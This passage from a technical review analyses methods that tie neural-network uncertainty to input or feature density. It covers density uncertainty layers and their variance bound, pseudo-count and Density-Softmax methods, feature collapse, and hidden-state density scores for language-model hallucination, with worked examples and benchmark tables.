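- The energy appears in the network's predictions. If gradients from the first objective reach $\omega$, training can improve the fit by lowering the energy at inputs where noise does the most damage. The energy is then no longer just a density estimate.
- The hidden features appear in the second objective. If its gradients reach the weights, training can raise the density by shrinking the features. Dividing 50 features by ten raises the best achievable log density by $50\ln10\approx115$ per example, and larger weights in the next layer can undo the effect on the predictions.

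In Park and Blei's notation, $\phi$ belongs to the first objective and $\omega$ to the second, which suggests that neither set of gradients should cross over. They say only that they optimise the two jointly. Lightning UQ Box, an open-source library of uncertainty methods, has an implementation that its tutorial, Lightning UQ Box's *Density Uncertainty Layer*, describes as based on their published code. The training step, in Lightning UQ Box's *Source code for lightning_uq_box.uq_methods.density_uncertainty*, adds everything into one loss:

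$$\text{prediction loss}-0.01\times\text{log density of the features}+\mathrm{KL}.$$

The training step differentiates the sum of the objectives, so gradients from each term reach every parameter that affects it. The objectives can be separated only inside the layers, by treating the features as constants when fitting the energy and the energy as a constant when fitting the predictions. Without this separation, the factor of 0.01 would reduce the energy term's effect on the features but not remove it.

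By default, Lightning UQ Box's optional pretraining phase, meant to stabilise the energy model, trains the predictions without the divergence. The regression loss averages squared errors over a batch, while the ELBO sums over all the examples. To match the ELBO, the divergence would have to be divided by the number of examples, but its default weight is 1.

### What the energies measure

The first layer's energy describes the input itself, but later layers' energies describe hidden features, which change during training. An invertible linear change, such as doubling all the features, is harmless because the refitted $\Sigma$ changes to match and the energy of each input stays the same, apart from the influence of the prior on $\omega$.

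A nonlinear layer can lose information by mapping a familiar and an unfamiliar input to the same features, which is known as feature collapse. Every later energy that depends only on those features is then the same for both inputs. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti (2023) suggests feature collapse as one reason methods based on feature density do worse unless they are tuned on OOD data, and argues that methods that fit Gaussians to the features of an unconstrained network are vulnerable to it. A residual network makes collapse harder because it carries $a_\ell$ forward unchanged and adds a correction to it, but the correction can still cancel $a_\ell$.

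The activation function can also limit the energy. Tanh keeps every feature between $-1$ and $1$, so the next layer's energy has a maximum. In an ordinary network without residual connections, such as the three-layer tanh network in the Lightning UQ Box tutorial, the output variance then levels off as the input moves farther from the data, so it can't be proportional to an energy that keeps growing.

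The constant $\beta^j$ leaves some variance everywhere, even where the energy is zero. It also differs between outputs, and so does the ratio between two inputs' variances. In the two-unit example, with $\gamma=0.1$ and $\beta=0.05$, the unusual input has 8.5 times the variance of the typical one. A second output of the same layer with $\gamma=0.01$ and $\beta=0.5$ would have a variance of 0.505 for the typical input and 0.58 for the unusual one, a ratio of 1.15. Park and Blei propose absorbing the constant into the energy, which would require adding 0.5 to the energy for the first output and 50 for the second.

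### What Proposition 1 guarantees for the whole network

Park and Blei don't claim that the whole network satisfies the criterion. Their Proposition 1 gives what they call a relaxed version, a lower bound on the variance of each network output:

$$\mathrm{Var}[a^j_{L+1}\mid x]\;\ge\;C\;\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}E_\ell(h_\ell)\Big].$$

It has three assumptions:

1. There are positive constants $m$ and $M$ such that the noise variance of every layer output lies between $mE_\ell(h_\ell)$ and $ME_\ell(h_\ell)$.
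2. The squared length of every weight vector $w_\ell^j$ is at most some number $W$.
3. The activation function never increases the distance between two values, which is true of ReLU.

Any network with finite weights meets the second assumption for some $W$. The first assumption fails for the layer as written, because at $h=0$ the variance is $\beta^j$ while the upper limit $ME(h)$ is zero. It holds if we use $E+1$ as the energy and set $m$ to the smallest of all the $\gamma^j$ and $\beta^j$ and $M$ to the largest.

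To see what the bound rests on, separate the last layer's new noise $u$ from everything that came before:

$$a^j_{L+1}=a^j_L+w^j\cdot h_L+u .$$

Given $h_L$, the noise has mean zero and variance at least $mE_L(h_L)$. It is uncorrelated with the other two terms, so the variance of the output is

$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{Var}(u\mid h_L)]+\mathrm{Var}[a_L^j]+\mathrm{Var}[w^j\cdot h_L]+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(a_L^j,\;w^j\cdot h_L).$$

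The last three terms add up to the variance of $a_L^j+w^j\cdot h_L$, which can't be negative. The new noise alone therefore gives

$$\mathrm{Var}[a^j_{L+1}\mid x]\ge m\,\mathbb E[E_L(h_L)] .$$

This much is certain, but it involves only the last layer's energy. Bringing in the earlier energies requires the variance of $a_L^j$ to survive the last step, and a negative covariance can cancel it. Park and Blei's proof uses the second and third assumptions to limit the covariance, but only in absolute value, so it allows large negative values. The worst case is

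$$\mathrm{Var}[a_L^j+w^j\cdot h_L]\ge\Big(\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[a_L^j]}-\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[w^j\cdot h_L]}\Big)^2,$$

and the right-hand side is zero when the two variances are equal. This step therefore doesn't show that $C$ is positive. With $C=0$, the proposition would be true of any model at all.

The cancellation arises easily in a network with several input variables and one hidden unit, with $\gamma=0.1$ in both layers and $\beta$ small enough to ignore. In this example, $a_1$ has mean 10 at both a common input and a rare one, and the second layer's weight is $-1$. ReLU passes $a_1$ unchanged and the second layer subtracts it again, so only the new noise remains. The second layer's Gaussian has variance 100 because the feature is usually close to 10.

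| | First-layer energy | Variance of $a_1$ | Variance of $a_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common input | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.050 |
| Rare input | 40 | 4 | 0.052 |

The rare input has 80 times the first-layer energy but only 4% more output variance. Its total energy averages about 40.5, so $C$ can be at most about 0.0013 for this network, although $m$ is 0.1.

A different argument does show that $C$ is positive if every $\Sigma_\ell^{-1}$ is positive definite. Let $\lambda$ be the smallest eigenvalue among these matrices, so that $E_\ell(h)\ge\tfrac12\lambda\|h\|^2$. Let $V$ be the variance of $a_L^j$ and $S$ the average of $\|h_L\|^2$.

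- If $S$ is below $V/(4W)$, the correction $w^j\cdot h_L$ is too small to cancel the earlier noise, and at least $V/4$ survives.
- If $S$ is larger, the features are large enough to have a high energy, and the new noise adds at least $m\lambda V/(8W)$.

Either way, each step preserves at least a share $\kappa=\min\big(\tfrac14,\tfrac{m\lambda}{8W}\big)$ of the variance. Applying this bound repeatedly gives the proposition with $C=m\kappa^{L-1}/L$. The positive-definite condition matters because Park and Blei allow zeros in $D$. If the energy does not depend on a feature, a layer can cancel noise through that feature without adding any of its own.

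This value of $C$ is positive, but with ten layers it is less than a millionth of $m$, so the guarantee has almost no practical use. Much larger variances are possible, but the proposition doesn't guarantee them.

The proposition also gives no upper bound on the variance, so it doesn't rule out high variance at common inputs. The assumptions do imply one, but it allows each layer to multiply the variance by as much as $(1+\sqrt{Wd})^2$, which is about 65 for a width of $d=50$ and $W=1$.

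This can reverse the order that the criterion is meant to enforce. Suppose another network with one hidden unit has $\gamma=0.1$ and $\beta=0.05$ in both layers and a second-layer weight of 5. At a common input with first-layer energy 0.5, $a_1$ has variance 0.10. If the unit is on, $a_2$ is $6a_1$ plus new noise, and its variance is about 3.7. At a rare input with first-layer energy 8, $a_1$ has variance 0.85. If the unit is off, the noise is not amplified, and $a_2$ has variance 0.90, about a quarter of the variance at the common input. So much noise at a common input would lower the likelihood. Training could reduce the noise by lowering $\gamma$ and $\beta$ in the first layer, but that would reduce both variances and could leave their order unchanged.

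### The toy regression

Park and Blei tested the layers on the cubic example, whose training inputs come from $[-4,-2]$ and $[2,4]$. They rescaled inputs and outcomes to mean 0 and variance 1, and used ordinary networks with one hidden layer of 50 units. Mean-field variational inference gave an uncertainty band that collapsed in the gap between the two intervals. Two methods that multiply a layer's values by random noise, variational dropout and rank-1 Bayesian networks, gave a flat band. They attribute the flat band to noise that doesn't adapt to the input's density. With density uncertainty layers, the band widened around 0.

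The first layer can't be responsible, since its energy is proportional to $x^2$ and is therefore zero at 0. The increase has to come from the second layer, whose energy describes combinations of hidden units. Two units are enough to show how. Let $h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+4)$ and $h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, ignore the first layer's noise, and fit a Gaussian with mean zero to the features of inputs spread evenly over the two intervals. The second layer's energy is then

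$$E_2(h)=\tfrac12\big(1.05\,h_1^2-4.8\,h_1h_2+5.7\,h_2^2\big).$$

| Input $x$ | First-layer energy | Hidden units | Second-layer energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 1.93 | $(0,0)$ | 0 |
| −3 | 0.48 | $(1,0)$ | 0.53 |
| 0 | 0 | $(4,0)$ | 8.4 |
| 3 | 0.48 | $(7,3)$ | 0.98 |
| 6 | 1.93 | $(10,6)$ | 11.1 |

In the training data, $h_1$ is small when $h_2$ is off and large when $h_2$ is on. At an input of 0, $h_1$ is fairly large but $h_2$ is off, a combination that never occurs in training, so the energy is high. At $-6$, both units are off and the energy is zero, even though this input is also outside the data.

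Other features give the opposite result. With $h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+2)$ and $h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(2-x)$, the second layer's energy is 0.32 at 0 and 0.99 at $-3$ and $3$, so it is lower in the gap than at the data.

A wide layer makes the favourable case more likely. Suppose all 50 units switch on or off at various points inside the gap. On each interval, every unit is either off or a linear function of $x$, so the training features fill at most four of the 50 dimensions. The features at 0 usually lie outside those four. The fitted Gaussian has little variance outside those dimensions, so it assigns these features a high energy, limited mainly by the prior on the energy model and the noise from the first layer.

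The units also need biases, the constants that determine where they switch on. The layer formula has none. Without them, every unit would be zero at input 0, the middle of the gap, apart from the noise $\eta$, so both layers' energies would be at or near their minimum there. The Lightning UQ Box version keeps a bias wherever the layer it replaces had one.

The plot is therefore good evidence that layers with single-peaked energies can produce a variance with a peak between two clusters. Park and Blei use it to illustrate how the uncertainty becomes more complex as layers are added. But they did not compare the band with exact inference, so the plot doesn't show whether the band's width at 0 is right.

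## Other ways to tie uncertainty to density

Density uncertainty layers make the noise in every layer depend on the density. Other methods use the density in only one place, and none requires the variance to be proportional to an energy.

| Where density enters | What the method guarantees if its assumptions hold |
|---|---|
| A count of labels at each input | Certainty grows with data where density is positive, and predictions return to the prior as the estimated density goes to zero |
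| Distances between features | Different inputs keep some minimum distance between their features |
| The scale of the output | Confidence disappears as the estimated density of the features goes to zero |
| The prior on the weights | At least one simulated shift resembles the real one, if test inputs fall only where training inputs do |

### Counting labels

If every training example had the same input, Bayesian classification would reduce to counting the examples in each class. The usual prior is a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of class probabilities. It has one positive parameter $\alpha_k$ per class, and the expected probability of class $k$ is $\alpha_k$ divided by the sum of the parameters. After $c_k$ observations of class $k$, the posterior is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters $\alpha_k+c_k$. Real inputs rarely repeat, so some methods use a pseudo-count,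 an estimate of how many training examples are relevant to a given input.

Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, use an encoder network to turn each input into a few features $z$. For each class they fit a density to those features with a normalising flow, an invertible network whose density has an exact formula. If the training set has $N_c$ examples of class $c$, the pseudo-count is

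$$\beta_c(x)=N_c\,p(z\mid c),$$

and the Dirichlet parameters are $1+\beta_c(x)$. Because a density integrates to 1, the pseudo-counts for class $c$ integrate to $N_c$ over the feature space. Charpentier and colleagues compare this to a budget of certainty, since more evidence in one region means less elsewhere. Earlier Dirichlet networks had no such limit and needed examples of foreign inputs during training. However, the budget applies to features, and nothing in it stops the encoder from sending foreign inputs to a dense region.

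The encoder and the flows are trained together. With a flat prior, the training objective would be an ELBO, but the term that rewards spread-out distributions is multiplied by $10^{-5}$, which removes nearly all of the ELBO's pressure against overconfidence.

Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, start from a fault in evidential deep learning, in which a network outputs the amounts to add to the Dirichlet parameters directly. They prove that the best possible fit adds $\nu\,p(y\mid x)$, where $\nu$ is a setting that the user chooses. The total evidence is then $\nu$ at every input, however much data there is nearby. Their remedy is to replace $\nu$ by the expected number of training examples around $x$:

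$$\mathrm{Dirichlet}\big(\alpha+n\,p(x)\,p(y\mid x)\big).$$

By Bayes' rule, $n\,p(x)\,p(c\mid x)=N_c\,p(x\mid c)$, so this agrees with the Posterior Network rule if both use densities on the same space. In practice, though, Carlotti and colleagues need only one density and can train it separately from the classifier.

Suppose there are ten classes, each $\alpha_k$ is 1, and the classifier assigns its top class a probability of 0.9. With a pseudo-count of 90, the expected probability of that class is $(1+81)/(10+90)=0.82$.

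| Pseudo-count | Expected probability of the favourite class | Variance of that probability | Variance summed over all ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.0087 | 0.081 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.0147 | 0.056 |
| 90 | 0.82 | 0.0015 | 0.003 |

The summed variance falls as the count rises, but the favourite class's own variance rises at first. A flat prior over ten classes implies that any one class probably has a low probability, and a few pseudo-observations of that class weaken this belief before more of them establish a new one. So even a rule built on density can violate the principle, depending on which variance is measured.

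### What the count guarantees

Carlotti and colleagues prove that if the density estimate and the classifier both converge to the truth, the Dirichlet distribution concentrates on the true class probabilities at each input. With a count of $s=n\,p(x)$, the variance of a class probability $\eta$ is close to $\eta(1-\eta)/s$ when $s$ is large, which is the reciprocal law for local averages. But the proof only requires the count to grow without limit, so it would work equally well with $\sqrt n\,p(x)$ or $n^2p(x)$. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that the variance is the right size for any finite amount of data.

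The value of $n\,p(x)$ depends on the unit of volume, so it isn't a count until someone fixes that unit. With 1,000 inputs and a density of 2 per metre, it is 2,000 per metre, or 20 per centimetre. The effect grows with the number of dimensions, and halving the values of all 640 features in a 640-dimensional input multiplies the density by $2^{640}$.

For CIFAR-10, Carlotti and colleagues fit Gaussians to 640 features of a trained classifier. They subtract the training set's average log density from each image's log density, divide by the standard deviation, and exponentiate the result. They do this to avoid numerical underflow, but it also removes the dependence on units. An image of average log density then has a density of 1 and a pseudo-count of 40,000, the size of the training set, which can hardly be the number of examples near it. An image's log density has to be 8.3 standard deviations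 below average before its count falls to 10 and the flat prior has equal weight. Dividing by the standard deviation also raises the density to a small power. If the 640 features were Gaussian, the standard deviation of the log density would be about 18, and halving the density would lower the count by only 4%.

The choice of scale affects the predictions. Carlotti and colleagues multiplied all the counts by factors from 0.1 to 10 and measured the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and a target. For images from CIFAR-100, which has other classes of object, the target is the uniform distribution. The score improved from 0.115 to 0.092 on CIFAR-10 but worsened from 0.213 to 0.419 on CIFAR-100. The AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 images stayed at 0.901.

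They compared the method with deep ensembles of five networks. One test used spectra from LAMOST, a Chinese survey telescope, with galaxies and quasars as the familiar classes and stars as the unfamiliar one.

| | Deep ensemble | Density-informed counts | Posterior Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 95.0% | 81.7% |
| Brier score, CIFAR-10 | 0.059 | 0.098 | 0.262 |
| AUROC, CIFAR-100 images | 0.907 | 0.900 | 0.769 |
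| AUROC, house numbers | 0.963 | 0.966 | 0.776 |
| Accuracy, galaxies and quasars | 89.3% | 89.3% | 73.3% |
| AUROC, stars | 0.743 | 0.679 | 0.532 |

A single network with a density estimate therefore performs almost as well as an ensemble on images, though it gives worse probabilities for familiar images. It performs worse than the ensemble on the spectra. Posterior Network used a different architecture from the other two methods, so its low scores may be partly due to the architecture rather than its rule.

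Carlotti and colleagues also removed the parts of their method one at a time. Without the density estimate, AUROC fell to about 0.50 on both foreign image sets. The total count is then the same at every input, so a score based on it can't rank inputs, and the drop is not strong evidence for density. An ordinary classifier's confidence would do much better than chance. Removing the classifier instead left AUROC at 0.900 and 0.969, while accuracy dropped to 10%. Detection in this method comes entirely from the density estimate, which screens inputs alongside the classifier.

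### Keeping features apart

Both pseudo-count methods measure density on learned features, at least for photographs. Any such method is vulnerable to feature collapse, in which a familiar and an unfamiliar input get the same features. A classifier is trained only to separate its classes, so a network that distinguishes cats from trucks can discard any information that doesn't help tell them apart. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) found the same problem when a Gaussian process takes a network's features as inputs and both train together.

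The standard remedy is a two-sided Lipschitz condition on the feature map $h$:

$$L_1\|x-x'\|\;\le\;\|h(x)-h(x')\|\;\le\;L_2\|x-x'\| .$$

The upper limit stops tiny changes in the input from causing large changes in the features, and the lower limit prevents collapse. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) describes two ways to impose these limits. One is to penalise gradients that are too large or too small. The other is spectral normalisation, which divides each weight matrix by the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.

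Spectral normalisation alone gives only the upper limit, and the lower one comes from residual connections. If a block computes $x+g(x)$, and $g$ multiplies distances by at most $c<1$, the block multiplies them by at least $1-c$ and at most $1+c$. These factors compound across blocks, so the lower limit can be very weak in a deep network. Ten blocks could shrink a distance to about a thousandth of its original size with $c=0.5$, and to a ten-billionth with $c=0.9$.

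For image classifiers, the lower limit can't hold everywhere. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and no continuous map from 3,072 dimensions to 640 gives every input a different output. The condition also assumes a way to measure distance between inputs, and *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) points out that a suitable one is hard to choose in high dimensions. Pixel distance, for example, is a flawed measure of how similar two images are, and a network that preserved it would inherit those flaws.

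Several methods combined these constraints with an uncertainty estimate in the early 2020s. Liu and colleagues' spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) replaces the last layer of a residual network with an approximate Gaussian process. Deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE), from *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning*, is similar but trains a sparse Gaussian process on the features. Deep deterministic uncertainty is simpler. It trains an ordinary classifier with spectral normalisation, then fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and uses the density as a stand-in for epistemic uncertainty. Mukhoti argues that this stand-in behaves correctly because epistemic uncertainty should fall when examples of a new kind are added to the training set. That is true of new kinds of example, but a density does not depend on the size of the training set, whereas a pseudo-count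 does through its factor $n$.

Later tests gave mixed results. Slavutsky and Blei ran an experiment with no training inputs between 0.3 and 0.7. SNGP correctly raised its variance in that gap but predicted poorly, while DUE predicted well but raised its variance at the ends of the input range. *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) still uses the constraints to protect a Gaussian process from collapse.

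Tight clusters of features may do some harm even without complete collapse. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) added a loss that pulls each example's features towards the average for its class. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 improved, but average AUROC across three foreign test sets fell from 0.948 to 0.937. The difference is small, and the detector had trained on house-number images, which made up one of those test sets.

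### Scaling the output by a density

Bui and Liu (2024), in *Density-Softmax*, let the density act on the prediction directly. A classifier's last layer computes a score for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Density-Softmax first multiplies the scores $g(z)$ by the density of the features:

$$p(y\mid x)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(p(z)\,g(z)\big).$$

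Training has three stages. The first fits the network with a gradient penalty. The second freezes the features and fits a normalising flow to them. The third rescales the density to lie between 0 and 1 and retrains the last layer with the density included. At zero density, every class has the same probability.

With ten classes again, and a score of 4.39 for one and 0 for the rest, Density-Softmax gives the favourite a probability of 0.9 when the density factor is 1. A factor of 0.5 reduces that probability to 0.5, and a factor of 0.1 reduces it to 0.15. Halving a pseudo-count from 90 to 45 would reduce the probability only from 0.82 to 0.75. Density-Softmax is therefore much more sensitive to density. It also has no term for the amount of data.

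This sensitivity makes the rescaling important. For the earlier 100-dimensional Gaussian, a change of one standard deviation in energy changes the density by a factor of more than 1,000. If the rescaling divided by the highest density in the training set, most familiar inputs would have scaling factors near zero, and the retrained layer would need huge scores to compensate.

Bui and Liu present the method as the solution to a worst-case problem in which unfamiliar inputs may have any labels. The safest prediction then mixes the ordinary prediction for familiar inputs with a uniform one for unfamiliar inputs, weighted by the probability that the input is familiar. Density-Softmax gives this prediction when the input is certainly familiar or certainly unfamiliar. In between, it needs that probability, which a rescaled density does not provide because the probability also depends on where unfamiliar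 inputs fall. The Lipschitz condition they state is also only the upper half of the two-sided one, so a network that gave every input the same features would satisfy it.

Their regression method, which Bui and Liu (2024), in *Density-Regression*, describe, makes the predictive variance inversely proportional to the density:

$$\sigma^2(x)=\frac{1}{2\,p(z)\,e^{s(z)}},$$

where $s$ is a learned linear function of the features. The density cancels out of the mean prediction. This resembles the reciprocal law for local averages, but that law describes only doubt about the function, and here the whole predictive variance follows it, including the noise. If the noise is the same everywhere, $s$ has to cancel the changes in density across the training data, and a linear function usually can't.

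They prove that the variance becomes infinite far from the data and zero where the density is infinite. They also state that the variance is always a monotonic function of the average distance to the training features. This claim fails between two equal clusters on a line, where the average distance is constant but a well-fitted density falls.

In one test, they trained models to predict temperature at one weather station from 2009 to 2016, then applied them to another station in 2022. The table gives the root mean squared error and the square root of the average predicted variance, both on a normalised scale.

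| Method | Error, same station | Stated | Error, new station | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Density-Regression | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| SNGP | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| DUE | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

Density-Regression's error rose by three quarters at the new station but its uncertainty did not rise, so the feature density evidently did not reflect the change. SNGP's and DUE's uncertainty did rise, though their predictions were much worse to begin with. At the new station, Density-Regression had a slightly lower calibration error than the ensemble, 0.23 against 0.25, but the spread across ten runs was about 0.1 for each.

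The uncertainty rose more when the inputs changed more. When a model trained to estimate depth from photographs of rooms was given driving scenes, its uncertainty rose from 0.038 to 0.136. Its error rose tenfold, from 0.036 to 0.36, so the increase in uncertainty was still far too small.

### Unusual features and foreign inputs

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* objects to measuring density on a classifier's features at all. Such a score can detect an unusual representation, but a foreign input may have an ordinary one. In one demonstration, the researchers trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The training task didn't require features that separate dogs from cats, and their features overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the features are from the nearest class average relative to their usual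 spread, reached an AUROC of 0.537. A pseudo-count based on these features would be high for most of the dogs, and the network would confidently classify them as cats.

To estimate how often this happens in larger models, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and foreign images, which no real detector could do. They treated its remaining errors as a limit for every feature-based method. Even with the features of a very large model trained on internet images, the classifier fell more than 5% short of the maximum AUROC on a difficult set of foreign images. The limit is not strict, since the Mahalanobis distance is quadratic and could in principle find differences that a linear classifier misses.

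Irrelevant features can also obscure useful ones. When the researchers kept only the directions in feature space that best separated ImageNet from a particular foreign dataset, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose by more than ten points on average. But those directions made detection worse on other foreign datasets, so a modeller who doesn't know which foreign inputs to expect can't choose the directions in advance. Better density estimation wouldn't help, because the problem lies in the features.

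The objection is strongest when feature density is used as a screen. Feature density can be partly defended as a measure of doubt about the function. If the discarded details have no effect on the outcome, two inputs that differ only in those details should have equal uncertainty. However, the classifier has evidence that the details have no effect only among its training classes, which do not include dogs.

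### Hidden states of language models

Large language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, compute a vector of hidden states for each token. Several recent methods use the density of these vectors to look for unreliable answers. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the basic score as

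$$U(x)=(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu),$$

where $h$ is the hidden state at a chosen layer, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the training examples' hidden states. This is twice a Gaussian energy. A variant subtracts the same score for a background collection of general web text. Up to a constant, the difference is twice the log ratio of two Gaussian densities, so it compares the task's own text with text in general instead of relying on one density alone.

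*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) averages the hidden states over the tokens of a generated answer and fits each density to the training examples for one task. A high score therefore means that an answer is unlike those examples, though the model may have seen plenty of similar text in its much larger original training set. A false answer to a routine question can also get a low score, because its hidden states can be ordinary.

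*Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (2025) says that density-based scores detect unfamiliar inputs well but help only in some cases to decide when a model should decline to answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) lists another use of hidden states, which is to train a classifier on them to predict whether a statement is true. This requires examples already labeled true or false, but it targets errors directly, whereas a density estimate uses no information about which answers were right.

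### A prior that depends on the test input

Slavutsky and Blei leave the output alone and change the prior. They object that in the usual Bayesian model a new test input does not alter the posterior over weights. This is true, but the predictive variance still depends on the input. The straight line through two clusters had a variance of 0.10 at 3 and 0.25 at 6 under one and the same posterior. What they add is a prior $p(\theta\mid x_{1:N},x^*)$ that changes with the test input $x^*$. For classification it is proportional to

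$$\exp\Big(\sum_{i=1}^N\sum_y\log p(y\mid x_i,\theta)+\sum_y\log p(y\mid x^*,\theta)\Big),$$

where the inner sums run over all the classes.

This is the likelihood of an invented dataset in which every training input, and the test input, has each label once. The invented labels pull predictions towards equal probabilities, and they outnumber the real labels. Suppose there are two classes and every real label in a region is class 1. Each training input there has two labels for class 1, one real and one invented, and one invented label for class 2. With a flexible model, the posterior's most probable value for the probability of class 1 is therefore $2/3$, however many examples there are.

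For numerical outcomes, the sum becomes an integral over a range of possible outcomes, with a noise variance of 1. If the range has width $R$ and midpoint $c$, the term for the test input is

$$-\tfrac R2\big(f(x^*)-c\big)^2+\text{constant}.$$

It acts like a measurement of the value $c$ at $x^*$ with noise variance $1/R$. In linear regression, such a measurement reduces an epistemic variance of $v$ to $v/(1+Rv)$. For example, with $R=4$, a variance of 0.5 falls to 0.17. Exact inference with this prior would therefore make the model more certain at the test input, the opposite of what Slavutsky and Blei intend. Any extra uncertainty in their regression experiments must come from other parts of the method.

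Conditioning a prior on the test input can be coherent if the function and the input distribution depend on each other, as in Seeger's proposal, because an input is then evidence about the function even without its label. But the beliefs that different test inputs would lead to must average to the belief held beforehand, since someone who knows which way their belief will shift should have shifted it already. This prior doesn't meet that requirement. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely, one giving class 1 a probability of 0.5 everywhere and the other 0.9 everywhere. Each test input multiplies the weight of the first by $0.5\times0.5=0.25$ and the weight of the second by $0.9\times0.1=0.09$. The odds move to 2.8 to 1 in favour of the first hypothesis, whatever the input is. After ten test inputs they are about 27,000 to 1, although nobody has observed a single label.

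The prior reflects a reasonable worry that a relationship learned in one setting may not hold in another. A coherent model could include this possibility by letting the weights differ between settings, so that data from one setting have less influence on predictions in another.

In practice Slavutsky and Blei approximate the posterior with a second network, which takes a summary of the training features and the features of $x^*$ and outputs a Gaussian over the last layer's weights. Training this network requires examples of shifted data, so they draw many small samples from the training set, some of which differ noticeably from the full dataset by chance. They call each pair of samples a synthetic environment. The training loss sums the losses over all environments and penalises differences between them. In the synthetic experiments, the samples contained 20 examples out of 500. A posterior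 based on 20 examples is naturally wider, which may explain some of the added uncertainty.

They prove that with enough random samples of the training data, at least one will probably be close to the unknown test distribution, provided that test inputs occur only where training inputs do. The number of samples needed can be very large. In one of their tests, 10% of the training images were blurred or otherwise corrupted, compared with 90% of the test images. Only about one in 110 million random samples of ten training images would contain at least nine corrupted ones. Milder shifts are easy to find, since about one sample in 600 is at least half corrupted.

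On the two synthetic problems, the method gave the most accurate predictions and was the only one with the right pattern of variance. On real data, it had the highest accuracy in all six image experiments and the lowest or close to the lowest error on three regression datasets. The real-data comparisons measured only the accuracy of the predictions, not the quality of the stated uncertainty. They included SNGP, DUE and density uncertainty layers, but no deep ensemble.

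## Trade-offs against standard approximate Bayesian training

Standard approximate Bayesian training leaves the variance to the prior, the data and the variational family. Tying it to density instead has costs that follow from the mathematics alone. For any distribution $q$ over the parameters,

$$\log p(Y\mid X)=\mathcal L(q)+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta\mid D)\big).$$

The left-hand side does not depend on $q$, so any decrease in the ELBO increases the divergence from the posterior by the same amount. A constraint removes distributions from the variational family, so it cannot raise the best achievable ELBO and may lower it. In the earlier example, where the constraint forced a straight line's variance up to 0.86 between two clusters, the ELBO fell by about 6.7. The decrease is zero only if an unconstrained solution already satisfies the constraint, as in linear regression.

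This doesn't prove that density uncertainty layers do worse than mean-field inference. The layers have deterministic weights and random noise, so they define a different model, and their ELBO bounds a different quantity, which means only experiments can show which method does better.

The outcomes also lose most of their influence on the variance. They still affect the learned features and the scales $\gamma$ and $\beta$, but for given features the inputs alone determine the shape of the energy. Suppose a function is hard to learn at a common input with energy 0.5 and easy at a rare one with energy 8, and the right variances are 0.4 and 0.1. A layer's variance is $\gamma E+\beta$, which can't be lower at the rare input. Getting the variance right at the common input with the least excess at the rare one requires $\gamma = 0$, so the variance no longer depends on density.

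Finally, the result no longer approximates the posterior of a stated prior over functions. Researchers can check mean-field inference on a small network by running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) with the same prior. For the layers, they could use HMC to sample the noise variables, but only after fixing the weights and energies at their trained values.

Standard methods have drawbacks too. Mean-field inference and dropout can fail to capture the uncertainty between clusters of training inputs, the Laplace approximation describes only one peak of the posterior, and a deep ensemble has no explicit prior either.

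### Image classification

Park and Blei trained two residual networks, ResNet-14 and the much larger WRN-28, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They averaged 25 samples per prediction and repeated each run with three random seeds. The baselines were mean-field inference, Monte Carlo dropout, variational dropout and rank-1 networks, plus SNGP and DUE on WRN-28. Each cell below gives the result for the layers (the full-rank version on WRN-28), followed by the best baseline result on that metric.

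| Network and dataset | Accuracy | Calibration error (ECE) | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-14, CIFAR-10 | 92.2%, 92.2% | 0.004, 0.013 | 0.226, 0.231 |
| ResNet-14, CIFAR-100 | 68.8%, 68.0% | 0.011, 0.041 | 1.110, 1.132 |
| WRN-28, CIFAR-10 | 96.4%, 96.2% | 0.010, 0.011 | 0.119, 0.128 |
| WRN-28, CIFAR-100 | 82.3%, 81.1% | 0.029, 0.032 | 0.684, 0.756 |

On the smaller network, the layers cut the calibration error by more than two thirds. On the larger one, the advantage nearly disappears, and the remaining gaps are within the spread between seeds. The log-likelihood result is more robust. On CIFAR-100 with WRN-28, the gap is 0.072, while the spread between seeds is 0.005 for the layers and 0.011 for the best baseline. Some of this gain must come from higher accuracy, however.

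The baselines may not have been fully tuned. For Monte Carlo dropout and variational dropout, Park and Blei chose the lowest of the three noise levels they tried, so an even lower one might have done better. Mean-field inference diverged at the usual learning rate and needed a lower one. On WRN-28 it reached 89.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a calibration error of 0.310. Overconfidence can account for at most 0.107 of that calibration error, because the network misclassified only that share of images. The network was therefore mostly underconfident, whereas the density criterion is meant to address overconfidence.

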